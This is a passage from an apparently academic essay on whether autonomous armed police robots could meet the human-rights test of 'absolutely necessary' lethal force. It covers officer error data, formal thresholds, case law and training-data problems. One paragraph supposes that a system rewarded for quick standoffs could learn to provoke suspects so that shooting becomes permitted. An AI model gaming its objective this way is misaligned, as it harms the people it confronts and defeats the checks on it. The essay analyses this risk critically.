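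Saxon reaches the same result through a legal argument. Officers may take their own safety into account when they judge whether lethal force is absolutely necessary. Saxon argues that when a suspect confronts an autonomous weapon instead, lethal force is necessary only if the suspect poses an immediate danger to other people nearby. Article 2(2) allows force in defence of "any person", and a robot is police property. Someone who smashes it commits a crime, and officers can arrest him for it later.

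| Situation | Officer at the scene | Robot alone |
|---|---|---|
| A man reaches into his jacket with nobody else nearby | Lethal force may be lawful if the officer has good reason to think he is drawing a gun | Unlawful, because the robot can wait and see |
| A man in an empty building shoots at whatever comes in | May be lawful | Unlawful, because the robot can absorb the shots or withdraw |
| A gunman runs towards a crowd | May be lawful | May be lawful if the robot cannot block or disable him in time |
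| A man holds a knife to a hostage's neck | May be lawful | May be lawful, but the robot may be able to get closer and try the spray first |

So the robot could lawfully use lethal force in fewer cases than an officer could. It can drive up to an armed man or put itself between him and someone else, which few commanders would order an officer to do, and a court could count either action as a lesser means than lethal force. There may be rare exceptions to the rule against using lethal force to defend the robot, such as when it is the only thing shielding hostages from a gunman and destroying it would endanger them. The robot may also defend officers who follow close behind it, though a court could ask why they needed to be there.

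This helps the kitchen robot less, because the person in danger is the hostage. The robot can risk losing an arm, but waiting would endanger the hostage if the knife is about to move.

None of the reasoning so far requires software to make the decision. A remotely operated robot also keeps officers out of danger, and its operator would not need to fire in self-defence either. The case for autonomy therefore depends on the narrower claim that software would decide better than a person watching the same video from a safe place.

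### How well officers decide

There seem to be no good figures on remote operators' mistakes, so the evidence comes from tests of volunteers at screens and from police shootings.

Psychologists often use a first-person shooter task in which participants see street scenes, then a man holding either a gun or something harmless, such as a phone, and have under a second to press "shoot" or "don't shoot". According to *How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot*, participants with a deadline of 630 milliseconds are more likely to shoot unarmed Black men than unarmed White men. With 850 milliseconds, the bias tends to show up in speed instead. Participants are faster to press "shoot" for armed Black men than for armed White men, and slower to press "don't shoot" for unarmed Black men than for unarmed White men. The extra fifth of a second seems to prevent some of the wrong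 shots, which is encouraging for any system that has time to wait.

*Police officers' prejudice and distrust towards racialized groups* (Stelter, Essien and colleagues, 2026) reports results from a version of this task given to 208 German police officers and 237 civilians, with 80 trials each and a limit of 850 milliseconds per trial. Both groups responded faster and made fewer errors when an armed man looked Arab than when he looked White. For unarmed men, the differences were not significant. These officers were therefore more likely to miss a gun held by a White man than one held by an Arab-looking man, but the study does not show that they would wrongly shoot more unarmed Arab men. The bias was spread across the sample, not limited to a few officers.

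Stelter and colleagues cite several earlier experiments with police that found a bias, others that found none, and one in which officers favoured Black targets. Nobody is in danger in these button-pressing tasks, so moving the operator to a safe room would not necessarily remove any bias found in them. The tasks also leave out talking, backing away and taking cover, which are most of an officer's alternatives to shooting.

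More realistic simulations suggest that stress makes things worse. *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force* (Li and Cui, 2026) reviewed 15 studies that tracked officers' and trainees' eye movements, many with only a few dozen participants. Stress may lead officers to expect a threat and to look less steadily at what is in front of them, and some respond to what they expect before they have seen it. Training improved where officers looked and how fast they reacted, but it did little to make experienced officers' decisions more accurate. If that last finding holds up, it helps the case for machines, because better training is the obvious alternative.

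Police make such errors in real shootings. *An Assessment of Deadly Force in the Philadelphia Police Department* (Fachner and Carter, 2015), funded by the US Justice Department, examined the city's police shootings. One of its categories was "threat perception failure", in which an officer mistakes a harmless object, such as a phone, for a weapon (KBIA, 2015). These failures accounted for 8.8% of shootings of Black suspects and 3.1% of shootings of White suspects, according to Splinter's *New DOJ report shows Philly cops are really unclear*. Police fired at unarmed people in 59 cases, often because they thought the person was reaching for a gun (Common Dreams, 2015).

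Those percentages do not show that prejudice caused the difference. KBIA noted that Black and Latino officers were more likely than White officers to make this mistake and shoot an unarmed Black suspect, and that White suspects were more often unarmed when police shot at them. The figures also leave out encounters where an officer correctly held fire.

In *What Factors Influence an Officer’s Decision to Shoot?*, Wheeler, Phillips and colleagues dealt with that problem by comparing 207 shootings by Dallas police with 1,702 occasions when officers drew their guns and did not fire. The best predictors of a shooting were whether the suspect was armed and whether an officer was injured. African Americans were less likely than White people to be shot. This is evidence against a simple story of bias, but the finding depends on when officers draw. If they draw on Black people with less reason, more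 of those encounters will end without a shooting and the shooting rate will look low.

Officers also often miss. PolitiFact found no national figures, but it described a 2008 study of the New York police by the research organisation RAND, which calculated the share of rounds fired that struck a suspect from 1998 to 2006. According to MEL Magazine, that share was 18% in gunfights and 30% when the suspect did not shoot back. The magazine also gave rates of 35% for New York in 2016, 44% for New York in 2017, and 33% for Los Angeles between 2012 and 2016. In *Hitting (or missing) the mark*, Donner and Popovich (2019) studied what predicts accuracy in Dallas police shootings and called officers "routinely inaccurate". Their study used 231 shootings from 2003 to 2017, according to funshoot's *Field Shooting Accuracy Study*.

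A robot with a steady mount would probably hit its target more often than an officer would, and so endanger fewer bystanders. But a more accurate weapon is worse for someone who should not have been a target, because a frightened officer's mistaken shots often miss.

The human record also varies widely between police forces, so a machine could do better than Philadelphia's officers and still be much worse than New Zealand's. Philadelphia averaged 4.3 police shootings a month between 2007 and 2013, according to Splinter. In all of New Zealand, police fired in three incidents in 2024, killing one person and injuring another, according to the New Zealand Police Association's *Calculated risks in tactical options report*. They deployed firearms 638 times, and in more than 99% of those cases they presented the weapon without firing.

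These sources do not measure how often officers kill when they did not need to. Whether the person was armed is a rough substitute, since someone who is surrendering may still have a weapon, and an unarmed man may be strangling someone. Human judgement is clearly fallible enough that a machine might make fewer errors, but nobody can yet say what error rate it would have to beat.

### Newsom's veto

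In politics, this argument has mostly supported robots with less-lethal weapons and a person at the controls. California's AB 2681 would have made it an offence to make, sell or operate an armed robot, with a fine of $100 to $2,000. The text in CalMatters' *AB 2681* (2024) also covered less-lethal weapons such as stun guns, and its exceptions for police were about as narrow as those in the Massachusetts bill. According to ACLU California Action (2024), nobody in either chamber voted against the California bill.

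Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 22 September 2024. Newsom (2024), in *AB 2681 Veto Message*, supported its aim but objected that it would ban some beneficial uses. His example was a standoff with an armed, barricaded suspect, where police sometimes send "remotely operated robots to deploy less-lethal force" to drive the suspect out or protect officers. The bill's author, Akilah Weber, told reporters she felt "blindsided" by late opposition, and she planned to try again, according to DroneXL's *California governor vetoes ban on armed police drones* (2024).

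Newsom's example fits the law well. An officer who has to go through the door may end up shooting in self-defence, and a robot with pepper spray may make the shooting unnecessary. However, the example does not justify letting police put a gun on the robot, which the veto also left open. A narrower exception for less-lethal weapons would have covered his example.

The federal bill for "de-escalation" drones rests on the same reasoning. To extend Newsom's argument to a drone that fires by itself, a supporter would have to show that software chooses better moments to spray than an operator does. The performance view will probably be tested first on such drones, since a mistaken spray usually causes pain and rarely kills.

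### Force that costs police little

The ACLU warned that the veto would let police "kill more often", as Davis Vanguard's *Governor Newsom Vetoes AB 2681* reported. Sending officers to confront an armed man is dangerous and expensive, which gives commanders a reason to try something else first. If a robot removes the danger and most of the expense, commanders may use force in situations they would once have left alone.

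If police used robots in more confrontations, the extra deaths could cancel out an improvement in accuracy. Suppose officers confront 1,000 armed people a year and kill two of them unnecessarily. Robots with half that error rate would kill one person unnecessarily in the same number of confrontations. But if police sent robots to 3,000 confrontations because they were cheap, the robots would kill three people unnecessarily, one more than the officers did. Anyone who defends a machine by its record therefore has to count the deaths from all its uses, including confrontations that would not have happened without it.

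Supporters can reply that the law already restricts such use. When no officer is at risk, lethal force is lawful less often, and the duty of planning and control covers the decision to send an armed robot at all. The New Zealand figures also suggest that police can bring out guns fairly often and almost never fire them. These replies are convincing for lethal force, provided that commanders obey the law and someone checks. They are less convincing for sprays and stun devices, which police may use much more freely and which occasionally kill. There seems to be no published evidence on how often police would use armed robots if they had plenty of them, so a trial should record every deployment as well as every shot.

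### An average and a single death

A lower rate of unnecessary killing does not show that any particular killing was necessary. Suppose officers would kill ten people unnecessarily next year and machines would kill four. If the family of one of the four goes to court, the government has to prove under Article 2 that force against this person was absolutely necessary, and it cannot do so by pointing to the six lives saved overall. The person might even be someone no officer would have shot, such as a deaf man who kept walking after a spoken warning.

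The objection is right about the court case, but it applies equally to people. A police force with an excellent record still has to justify each shooting, but nobody concludes that it should be barred from employing officers. A state could use machines on the same terms, with a full review after every death.

Average performance matters at an earlier stage, when the state chooses its equipment. Nobody knows then who might face lethal force, so the most a planner can do for that person is to make an unnecessary killing less likely. This seems to me the best reply, but it works only if the equipment lowers the risk for everyone.

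If the total number of mistaken killings fell from ten to four but all four victims were deaf, the state would have moved the danger onto deaf people. Every robot would also run the same software, so one flaw could cause deaths in many places before anyone corrected it, whereas officers' mistakes are more scattered. Developers would need to report error rates for each group as well as overall.

The law requires that each use of force be absolutely necessary, or at least that there be good reasons at the time to think it is, so "good enough" has to mean more than "better than officers". A low error rate is evidence that a policy meets the legal standard, although a very low rate is statistically hard to prove by testing.

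### Saxon's reasons for keeping people involved

Saxon makes much of the legal case for these machines but does not endorse their regular use. He allows that they might be justified in some situations, such as when they could free mistreated captives faster and more accurately than people, or when the only officers available had a history of abuse. But he argues that using them regularly would deny officers the chance to reason about moral and legal questions, and so infringe freedom of thought, a right that states may not suspend even in an emergency. He thinks this loss would usually outweigh the gain in protecting life, and he cites countries that allow assisted dying to show that dignity can sometimes outweigh life.

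This is a weak reason to accept more deaths. An officer who no longer decides when to shoot can still think freely, and Saxon concedes that using such weapons does not in itself restrict thought. Unlike someone who asks for assisted dying, a hostage has not agreed to run a greater risk so that police can exercise their judgement.

Saxon's practical points are better. A commander needs experience to recognise when a machine can lawfully be used, and few commanders will gain it if machines handle most standoffs. He also points out that police must escalate force gradually, which removes much of a machine's speed advantage. He therefore favours a "co-active" design, in which people and machines work as a team and people share in decisions that involve values.

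The absence of risk to officers supports his point, because a robot that can safely wait can usually also wait for a person to answer. Autonomy would add most when someone else is about to die and an operator would be too slow, as when the knife starts to move in the kitchen, but the machine also has the least time then to find out whether it is wrong.

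## Can the test be written as a specification?

Before a robot can decide whether to fire, its developers have to define "necessary" precisely enough to build and test the software. The SAS soldiers' rules of engagement in Gibraltar, which the European Court of Human Rights reproduced in *McCann*, came close to such a specification. They covered acts "likely to endanger" a life and required a warning first unless "any delay in firing could lead to death or injury". Soldiers can work with words like "likely" and "could", but a programmer has to decide how probable the harm must be, because in a hostage crisis almost any delay could lead to a death.

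### A formal version

Let h be the history, meaning everything the robot's sensors have recorded so far. Let K be the event that this person kills or gravely injures someone within the next Δ seconds. P(K | h, a) is then the probability of K, given that history, if the robot now takes action a. The closest formal version of the law would let the robot use lethal force only under four conditions:

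1. Threat: if the robot does nothing, the danger is at least θ, so P(K | h, nothing) ≥ θ.
2. Last resort: for every less harmful action a′ that is still open, the danger stays at or above τ, so P(K | h, a′) ≥ τ.
3. Bystanders: the probability that the lethal action kills or gravely injures anyone else is at most β.
4. Origin: the situation did not arise from an avoidable earlier choice by the system or its operators.

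Somebody has to choose θ, τ, β and Δ.

The formula concerns one person's likely conduct, as individualised assessment requires. In his United Nations report, Heyns pictured necessity as a ladder of force and proportionality as a limit on how high police may climb. In the formula, the last-resort condition serves as the ladder, and K sets the limit because it covers only death and grave injury. Arrest and riot control therefore cannot justify killing on their own, as Heyns's "protect life" principle requires. He also wanted the law to treat any use of a firearm against a person as potentially lethal, so a robot that aimed at the leg would have to meet the same conditions.

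The probabilities depend on h, not on what was in the man's pocket. A shot can therefore meet every condition and still turn out to be a mistake. This fits the honest belief rule as long as the estimates are sound.

### The hostage scene in numbers

Suppose the kitchen robot also carries a stun device, and its software makes the following estimates (the numbers are invented). The man will kill the hostage with probability 0.40 if the robot does nothing, 0.30 if police talk to him, 0.20 if the robot uses the stun device and 0.05 if it shoots him. Nobody else is in the room, and the bullet is very unlikely to hit the hostage.

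| Value of τ | Is talking (0.30) adequate? | Is the stun device (0.20) adequate? | May the robot shoot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | No | No | Yes |
| 0.25 | No | Yes | No |
| 0.35 | Yes | Yes | No |

The robot may shoot only if τ is 0.20 or lower, although the man, the knife and the estimates are the same in every row. It could not shoot at all if θ were 0.50, which would require an attack to be more likely than not. Many people would find that too strict when a knife is at someone's throat.

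No court seems to have given τ, θ or Δ a value. The closest thing to a number is Heyns's "seconds, not hours", but he wrote that as a UN expert.

To illustrate what depends on τ, suppose that a shot kills the man nine times in ten. Over 100 standoffs, about 20 hostages would die if the robot always used the stun device, and about 5 if it always shot. Shooting would save 15 hostages and kill 90 men, or six men per hostage saved. The stun device would have been enough in 80 of the 100 standoffs. A rule that minimised total deaths would forbid shooting here, but the law does not seem to weigh the two lives equally, since the man can end the danger by putting the knife down and the hostage cannot. Still, it is unclear from the words "absolutely necessary" whether a ratio of six to one is acceptable, or twenty to one.

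The last-resort condition also never compares the lesser means with the shot. If shooting would leave the danger at 0.19 instead of 0.05, the formula with τ = 0.10 would still let the robot kill the man to reduce the hostage's risk by one percentage point. A designer could fix this by requiring the shot to reduce the danger by at least some amount δ, but no court has supplied a value for δ either.

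The other, more serious gap is that the test doesn't say a′ must cover plans as well as single actions. For example, the robot could keep talking with the gun aimed and fire only if the knife starts to move. If the man would attack in 30% of cases and the robot could stop two attacks out of three, the danger under this plan is 0.10. With τ = 0.15, an immediate shot fails the test once this plan is on the list. If the designer compares the shot only with talking and stunning, it passes, and the robot shoots too early.

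### Closeness in time or the last chance

The length of the window Δ can change the result as much as τ does. Suppose the man has a 1% chance of attacking each second. The chance that he attacks within three seconds is about 3%, and within a minute it is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45%. If θ is 0.40, a robot with a three-second window must hold fire and a robot with a one-minute window may shoot, even though the man is equally dangerous in both cases.

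Some American police training uses a much looser definition of imminence. Page quotes a handbook by two career FBI agents that defines an imminent danger as one that "could happen at any moment". In the formula, this lowers θ almost to zero, since nearly anyone with a weapon within reach could attack at any moment. Page also points out that a department's policy can require both necessity and imminence, as Cleveland's does, without ruling out shooting someone who makes a suspicious movement, because officers must interpret the two words.

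Other authorities do not always require imminence. Ben Jones, an ethicist at Penn State, wrote in 2023 that criminal law often lets civilians kill only against an imminent threat but has long exempted police, who under the old common law could shoot any fleeing felon they could not otherwise stop from escaping. Heyns would make no exception for grave threats that are not imminent, but a teaching module by UNODC, the UN's drugs and crime office, gives two examples that Principle 9 could cover: a serial killer breaking out of a high-security prison and a driver who goes through a roadblock when police fear a terrorist attack. The module cites *M.D. v. Turkey* (1997), in which the former European Commission of Human Rights accepted the shooting of an escaping bombing suspect.

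Imminence might instead mean the last chance to prevent the harm. Suppose the man says he will kill the hostage in ten minutes, and he is about to drag her into a back room that the police and the robot can't enter. The killing is still minutes away, but the last chance to stop it is about to pass. If he swings the knife now and the robot can block it with its arm, the harm is seconds away, but shooting is not the last chance to prevent it.

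The last-chance reading would let the designer drop Δ, but it would also allow some killings that human rights law plainly forbids. If a′ includes plans that begin with waiting, the last-resort condition already covers the last-chance requirement, because waiting counts as a lesser means whenever police could still act in time later. But police might believe that a man boarding a ship will murder someone next year in a country where they cannot reach him. Shooting him on the gangway could be their last chance to stop him, yet it would rest on a forecast that a year of events might overturn. Keeping Δ short prevents that kind of killing.

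The safer specification requires both a short window and no later opportunity. It gives less protection to hostages like the woman the man is dragging into the back room. A court might accept a longer window for her, since he is already using violence against her, but the designer would have to guess whether it would.

### How a robot could create the necessity

Software can check the threat, last-resort and bystander conditions at the moment of firing, but not the origin condition, which depends on what would have happened if the robot or its operators had acted differently earlier.

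Two invented policies each handle 100 standoffs. The first drives the robot straight at the man. Fifty men panic and press the knife to the hostage's neck, and the robot shoots them. The second stops the robot at the door and starts talking. Only ten men then press the knife to the hostage's neck, and the robot shoots them. An evaluator who looks only at the moment of firing would give both policies perfect marks, because every shot was the last resort by then, even though the first policy kills five times as many people.

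Training could make this worse. Suppose developers reward a system for ending standoffs quickly and penalise it only for shots that fail the first three conditions. Frightening the man then increases its reward, because a knife pressed to a throat turns a forbidden shot into a permitted one. The system could learn to do this without anyone intending it. It could also use up its spray early, leaving one fewer alternative to shooting. Police officers can cause a similar problem without misconduct. Page describes how an officer who avoids eye contact and keeps scanning a person's hands can make an innocent person fidget in ways that look like the start of an attack.

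Necessity is therefore a property of the whole policy. Let r(π) be the probability that policy π leads to a situation in which killing meets the first three conditions. The origin condition requires r(π) to be about as low as it would be under any available policy that protects the hostage equally well. Nobody can check this from a recording of one shooting, because it requires comparing the policy with others that the developers did not choose. Heyns describes the corresponding duty by saying that states must take precautions "upstream", before anyone has to decide whether to pull the trigger.

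However, the origin condition should not determine whether the robot fires. If the robot has made a mistake and the man is now about to kill the hostage, strictly enforcing the condition would let her die because of a police error. In *McCann*, the fault lay in the planning, not the shots. A specification should follow the same division, with the first three conditions governing each use of force and the origin condition governing the design of the policy and the conduct of the operation.

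### *Barnes v. Felix*

American judges have recently had to decide how far back to look. In April 2016 Roberto Felix, a law enforcement officer near Houston, stopped Ashtian Barnes over unpaid tolls. When Barnes began to drive away, Felix jumped onto the car's doorsill and, unable to see inside, fired two shots, killing Barnes. He fired the first shot two seconds after stepping onto the sill. The lower courts considered only those two seconds, under a "moment-of-threat" rule, and found that Felix could reasonably have feared for his life.

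The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected that rule in *Barnes v. Felix* (2025). The U.S. Constitution's Fourth Amendment requires force to be objectively reasonable, a looser standard than absolute necessity, but the Court held that the inquiry "has no time limit". Earlier events can make an ambiguous movement look more or less threatening. They can also help the officer. In an earlier case, the Court had approved shots at an almost stationary car, partly because the driver had just led police on a dangerous chase for more than five minutes.

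The designer must therefore make h go back far enough, because a policy that used only the last two seconds of video would repeat the lower courts' error. But *Barnes* treats past events as evidence of how dangerous the person is, whereas the origin condition concerns whether those events caused the danger. The Court expressly left open whether creating a dangerous situation counts against an officer, so it did not decide whether it mattered that Felix had jumped onto the car.

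Federal appeals courts had already given different answers, which Judge Higginbotham (2025) collected when *Barnes v. Felix* returned to the Fifth Circuit. The Sixth Circuit had said that deadly force may be excessive if an officer unreasonably put himself in harm's way. The Tenth considered whether the officer's "reckless or deliberate conduct" had contributed to the need for force. The Fourth had called the officer's part in creating the danger irrelevant. The Sixth and Tenth Circuits' approaches would produce different origin conditions, and the Fourth's would produce none.

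The Fifth Circuit ruled for Felix again, finding that he had done what he was trained to do. Investigators had found a loaded handgun under the driver's seat, but Felix had not known about it, so it could not count in h. The outcome is surprising because Higginbotham had written in 2024 that he would have found the shooting unreasonable if the moment-of-threat rule had not bound him. The rule no longer applied in 2025, yet he wrote the opinion that found the shooting reasonable. If one judge can reach opposite conclusions from the same two minutes of video, an engineer will struggle to derive the law's threshold from the judgments.

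Considering more of the facts does not always favour the police. Minnesota Lawyer (2026) reports that the Eighth Circuit, reconsidering a different case after *Barnes*, again ruled against an officer who had fired a launcher. *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), filed with the Supreme Court in February, argues that the Fifth Circuit has in effect revived the old fleeing-felon rule for any detainee who poses a "risk of flight".

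Justice Brett Kavanaugh's separate opinion in *Barnes* comes closest to showing a judge work through the last-resort condition. Kavanaugh wrote that when a driver pulls away from a traffic stop, the officer can let him go, chase him, shoot at the tyres or try to stop the car by jumping on or reaching in. He described the dangers of each option, citing more than 500 bystanders reported killed in police chases between 2017 and 2022, and concluded that none was particularly good or safe. He did not estimate how likely each option was to end in a death, which a policy would have to do.

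### Putting an open standard into software

Arkin's governor, which he designed for war, is the best-known attempt to program rules on lethal force. As *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) explains, the governor is a separate module that intercepts any lethal command from the rest of the system, gathers the evidence in logical form and checks it against a list of prohibitions and obligations. A police version might contain the prohibition "do not fire at a person who is surrendering". Such a rule is easy to write and inspect. But as *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) objects, the system has to classify the situation before any coded rule applies. Once the software has decided that the man is not surrendering and that no lesser means would work, little remains for the governor to check.

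*A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026) describes a newer design for robots that handle objects. It combines a continuous estimate of risk with symbolic checks on whether an action complies with the rules. That structure suits the formal version well, since a trained network could estimate the probabilities and a few lines of readable code could compare them with the thresholds θ and τ, which someone would still have to supply.

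Governors have more trouble with the origin condition, because they judge single actions or short plans. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) proposes judging the whole course of a system's behaviour and keeping a running total, called "mechanical guilt", of how far it has strayed from what is acceptable. A robot that charged at the man would add to this total before it fired, if its designers had classed charging as a deviation. This could detect some cases in which the robot itself created the necessity, but the designers would have to know beforehand which ways of approaching people provoke them.

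Formal legal logic offers a way to handle exceptions. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) contrasts chains of fixed rules, which are transparent but rigid, with systems in which arguments attack and defend one another. In the kitchen, "he is holding a knife to her neck" supports firing, "he lowered it" attacks that argument, and "he raised it again" attacks the reply. A lawyer could follow and challenge each step. But the logic does not provide the weight of each argument, so deciding which argument wins still requires deciding how much danger is enough.

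The newest approach is to give a language model the principle in ordinary words and let it interpret them. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tested how consistently models do this. The researchers took 56 rules from the principles that Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, and asked five openly available models whether replies in real chatbot conversations complied. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. One of the five most disputed rules called for "caution and conservative judgment", and people would want something similar from an armed robot.

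The researchers measured disagreement by entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of models giving each answer. Five models that agree score 0, and a three-to-two split scores 0.97 if the logarithm is base 2. Rewriting a rule usually reduced the score, as did telling the models how to interpret it, for instance narrowly or according to its purpose. Similar work on "absolutely necessary" would be useful, although five models can agree on the wrong threshold. All five also leaned towards broad readings by default, which protects people when the text is a ban but would permit more killing if it is an exception such as "in defence of any person".

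Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, found that models can turn a flexible standard into a fixed number without being told to. They asked 26 models and 500 people about 25 quantities that the law might judge by reasonableness. About half of the people gave reasonable amounts, and the rest gave ideal ones. The models' answers were mostly within the human range but much more uniform. Nearly all the models answered 24 when asked how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. The models also gave the state more latitude than people did. Their median answer was 90 days for immigration detention before removal, compared with 10 days for people, and 15 minutes for a traffic stop, compared with 12.

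None of the questions concerned lethal force, and the researchers told the models to answer without reasoning, so a model that reasoned first might do better. Even so, a robot that relied on a language model might use a value of τ that nobody chose and that favours the police. Agreement with the public would not be enough to fix this. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) places deadly force among the standards designed to weigh interests, so a poll of ordinary opinion cannot settle them.

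Judges narrow vague words by deciding cases, and *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) suggests that developers do something similar by giving models a varied set of human decisions along with the principles. The European Court's judgments would be an obvious start. However, a model may learn which side won without learning why. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), researchers extracted the passages that models appeared to rely on when predicting violations of the European Convention. A legal expert judged these passages neither supportive nor sufficient in nine of ten cases with one extraction technique and seven of ten with another. The techniques may be partly responsible for these results, but a government could hardly defend a killing with reasons of that quality.

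New judgments would also have to reach machines already in service. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose attaching legal instruments to each AI system. Software would evaluate these instruments as the system acts, using the legislation and court decisions in force at that moment. Their definition of an AI agent includes autonomous weapons. A ruling like *Barnes* could then take effect quickly across a fleet, though it would not specify a value for τ.

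### Whether the law should state the numbers

Leaving the thresholds open causes problems. Police Chief Magazine's *Justification of Law Enforcement’s Use of Force* criticizes case-by-case analysis for creating legal uncertainty, both for officers and for the people they use force against. Machines add another problem, because a policy that shoots in some situations and not in others in effect has a threshold, even if nobody wrote one down. If the law does not set that threshold, the manufacturer's engineers will, or it will emerge by accident in training, and the public may never learn what it is.

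The case for leaving these terms open is that nobody can foresee every situation. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) holds that words like "reasonable" resist formalisation "because they are supposed to", and cites the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who called this quality the open texture of law. If the threshold were a published number, police could also steer an encounter until the estimate passed it, and an official figure of 0.20 might make a guess look like a measurement. Yet the same paper calls for computational guardrails for safety-critical autonomous systems. An armed police robot is such a system, and the law that governs it depends on the kind of word the paper would leave unformalised.

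The argument for open wording is persuasive for courts, which decide one past case at a time and can give reasons, but it is much weaker for a machine, because somebody must fix its behaviour beforehand. A legislature could set public minimum thresholds for every armed system, and judges could still find a particular killing unlawful even if the system had met them. This would keep most of the benefit of open wording and take the choice of thresholds away from manufacturers. The temptation to steer encounters towards the threshold would remain, so the origin condition would still matter.

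An experiment could test how far the law already fixes the value of τ. Researchers could give judges and human rights lawyers the kitchen scene with the probabilities stated, vary only the chance that the stun device fails, and record the probability at which each of them first accepts the shot. They could then change other facts, such as the hostage's age or whether the man is mentally ill. If the answers clustered around one value, the law would already have a threshold, and refusing to state it would be a defect. If the value changed with the facts in ways most of the judges shared, engineers would need a longer formula but could still write one. If the answers were scattered, there would be no agreed standard to encode, and choosing τ would be a political decision for a parliament.

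## Can the test be learned from data?

If nobody can write down a threshold for absolute necessity, developers might try to train a system to find one. They would show a neural network many moments from confrontations, each labelled by whether lethal force was absolutely necessary at that moment, and adjust the network until its answers matched the labels. The lack of a definition would not in itself prevent this, since networks learn to recognise cats without one. But anyone can confirm that a picture shows a cat, whereas the labels for lethal force would have to come from court judgments, police records, simulations or experts, and each source has gaps.

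### Court judgments

The European Court's judgments carry the most authority, but they are few and unrepresentative. A case reaches the Court only if someone complains, normally after going through the national courts. Families complain about deaths, but not when police persuade a hostage-taker to surrender. A network trained on the judgments would therefore have hardly any examples of officers rightly holding fire, which is what the network would have to do nearly all the time.

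The verdict also covers the whole operation, so it can be a poor label for the shot.

| Case | Verdict | The judges' reasons | What a network might learn from the verdict alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| *McCann* | Violation | The soldiers honestly believed they had to fire, but the planning was at fault | Hold fire when a suspected bomber seems to reach for a detonator |
| *Fraisse* | Violation | The gendarmes could use force, but the state had prepared them badly | Never use force against violent protesters |
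| *Bubbins* | No violation | The officer honestly saw a deadly danger, though the gun was a replica | Shooting this man was correct |

Lawyers could fix the first two rows by labelling each shot separately from the planning. *Bubbins* is harder to fix because the Court excused the officer's mistake under the honest belief rule, but did not find that anyone's life had really depended on the shot. If developers label such cases "necessary", the network will learn which mistakes judges forgive, and may repeat them even where better sensors or a longer wait would have let it avoid them. Developers would need one label for whether the officer had good reasons to see a threat, which in *Bubbins* would be yes, and another for whether the threat was real, which would be no.

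### The outcome nobody sees

There are far more police records and body-camera recordings than judgments, and they can include encounters in which officers did not fire. The Dallas study of officers who drew their guns had about eight such encounters for every shooting. Officers' written accounts are less reliable as labels, because officers know what the law requires them to have believed. The physical evidence also may not fit their accounts, as in *Nachova*.

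The most important label is whether a person would attack if police held fire. Let Y = 1 if they would, and Y = 0 if not. A shot is necessary in fact only if Y = 1. Police observe Y when they hold fire, but even perfect footage of a shooting doesn't show it. If police shoot a man holding a knife in a kitchen, nobody finds out whether he would have put it down ten seconds later.

Suppose officers confront 1,000 armed people (the numbers are invented). They shoot 100 and hold fire with the other 900, of whom 18 attack someone. The data don't show how many of the 100 would have attacked if they had not been shot. It could be anywhere from none to all of them, so every shooting may have been necessary, or none. If the officers had always held fire, there would have been between 18 and 118 attacks. Data from a million encounters in the same proportions would not narrow that range as a percentage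 of encounters.

Officers presumably fired at the people who looked more dangerous, sometimes because of things the camera missed. Developers would therefore be taking a risk if they assumed that the people who were shot resembled those who were not. A network that learned about waiting only from the milder cases might wait too long in a severe one, and a hostage could die.

Comparing officers is a better way to solve the problem. If two officers face nearly the same situation and only one shoots, what happens when the other holds fire is evidence about whether the shot was necessary. The same comparison works between police forces. New Zealand's police almost never fire the guns they deploy, so their records for 2024 alone should contain hundreds of cases that show what happened when officers held fire, probably including some in which officers elsewhere would have shot. These records may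 be the most useful evidence any police force has on whether shooting is a last resort. They would not cover situations in which every trained officer shoots, and armed people in New Zealand may behave differently from armed people in Texas.

The law does not require hindsight, so a system would need only a sound estimate of the probability that Y is 1, given what its sensors had recorded. But it can learn that probability only from cases in which somebody waited.

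### Simulators and expert ratings

In a simulator, developers can run the same standoff twice, shooting in one run and waiting in the other, but the simulated hostage-taker does only what they programmed him to do. If they assume that 30% of hostage-takers give up within a minute, the network will learn that rate, whether or not it is true of real ones. Simulation is more useful for physical questions, such as how fast a knife can move or whether pepper spray will reach someone across a room.

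Experts can rate scenes that no court ever considered, including ones that ended peacefully. They can also watch a recording that stops at the moment of decision, which suits a test that depends on what was known at the time. But like courts, they cannot see what would have happened under a different decision. Police trainers might also accept a shot that human rights lawyers would reject, so whoever picks the panel would in effect choose the threshold τ.

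### Bias in the records

Human Rights Watch warns that developers' biases can enter a weapon through their choice of training data. Past policing can also introduce bias, even if the developers have none. Suppose 1% of people in each of two districts carry an illegal gun, and police search 1,000 people in one district and 100 in the other. They will find about ten guns in the first and one in the second. A network trained on the number of guns found, but not the number of searches, would rate people in the first district as ten times as dangerous.

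Deleting race from the data would not remove the bias if district, clothing or time of day correlated with race. Using officers' decisions as labels would make the bias worse. If officers shot members of one group on weaker evidence, a network trained to predict when officers shoot would do the same, and its developers could report high accuracy because its predictions matched the officers' decisions. Labels based on what the person facing the officer did are better, but some of that information is missing after a shooting.

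More data on harmless people would help, because a network has to learn how people look when they are fetching a phone, having a seizure or failing to hear a warning. Human Rights Watch objects that developing and training these weapons would probably require mass surveillance, which it considers neither necessary nor proportionate. Volunteers and actors could supply some of the recordings, but perhaps not enough recordings of rare conditions.

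### Recognising a gun

Whether someone is holding a gun should be one of the easier things to learn, because people can check the answer. Detectors do well on test images. Dumitru and Spînu (2026), in *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance*, report a mean average precision of 0.947 out of 1 for their weapon detector. This measure combines the share of weapons a detector finds with the share of its detections that are correct.

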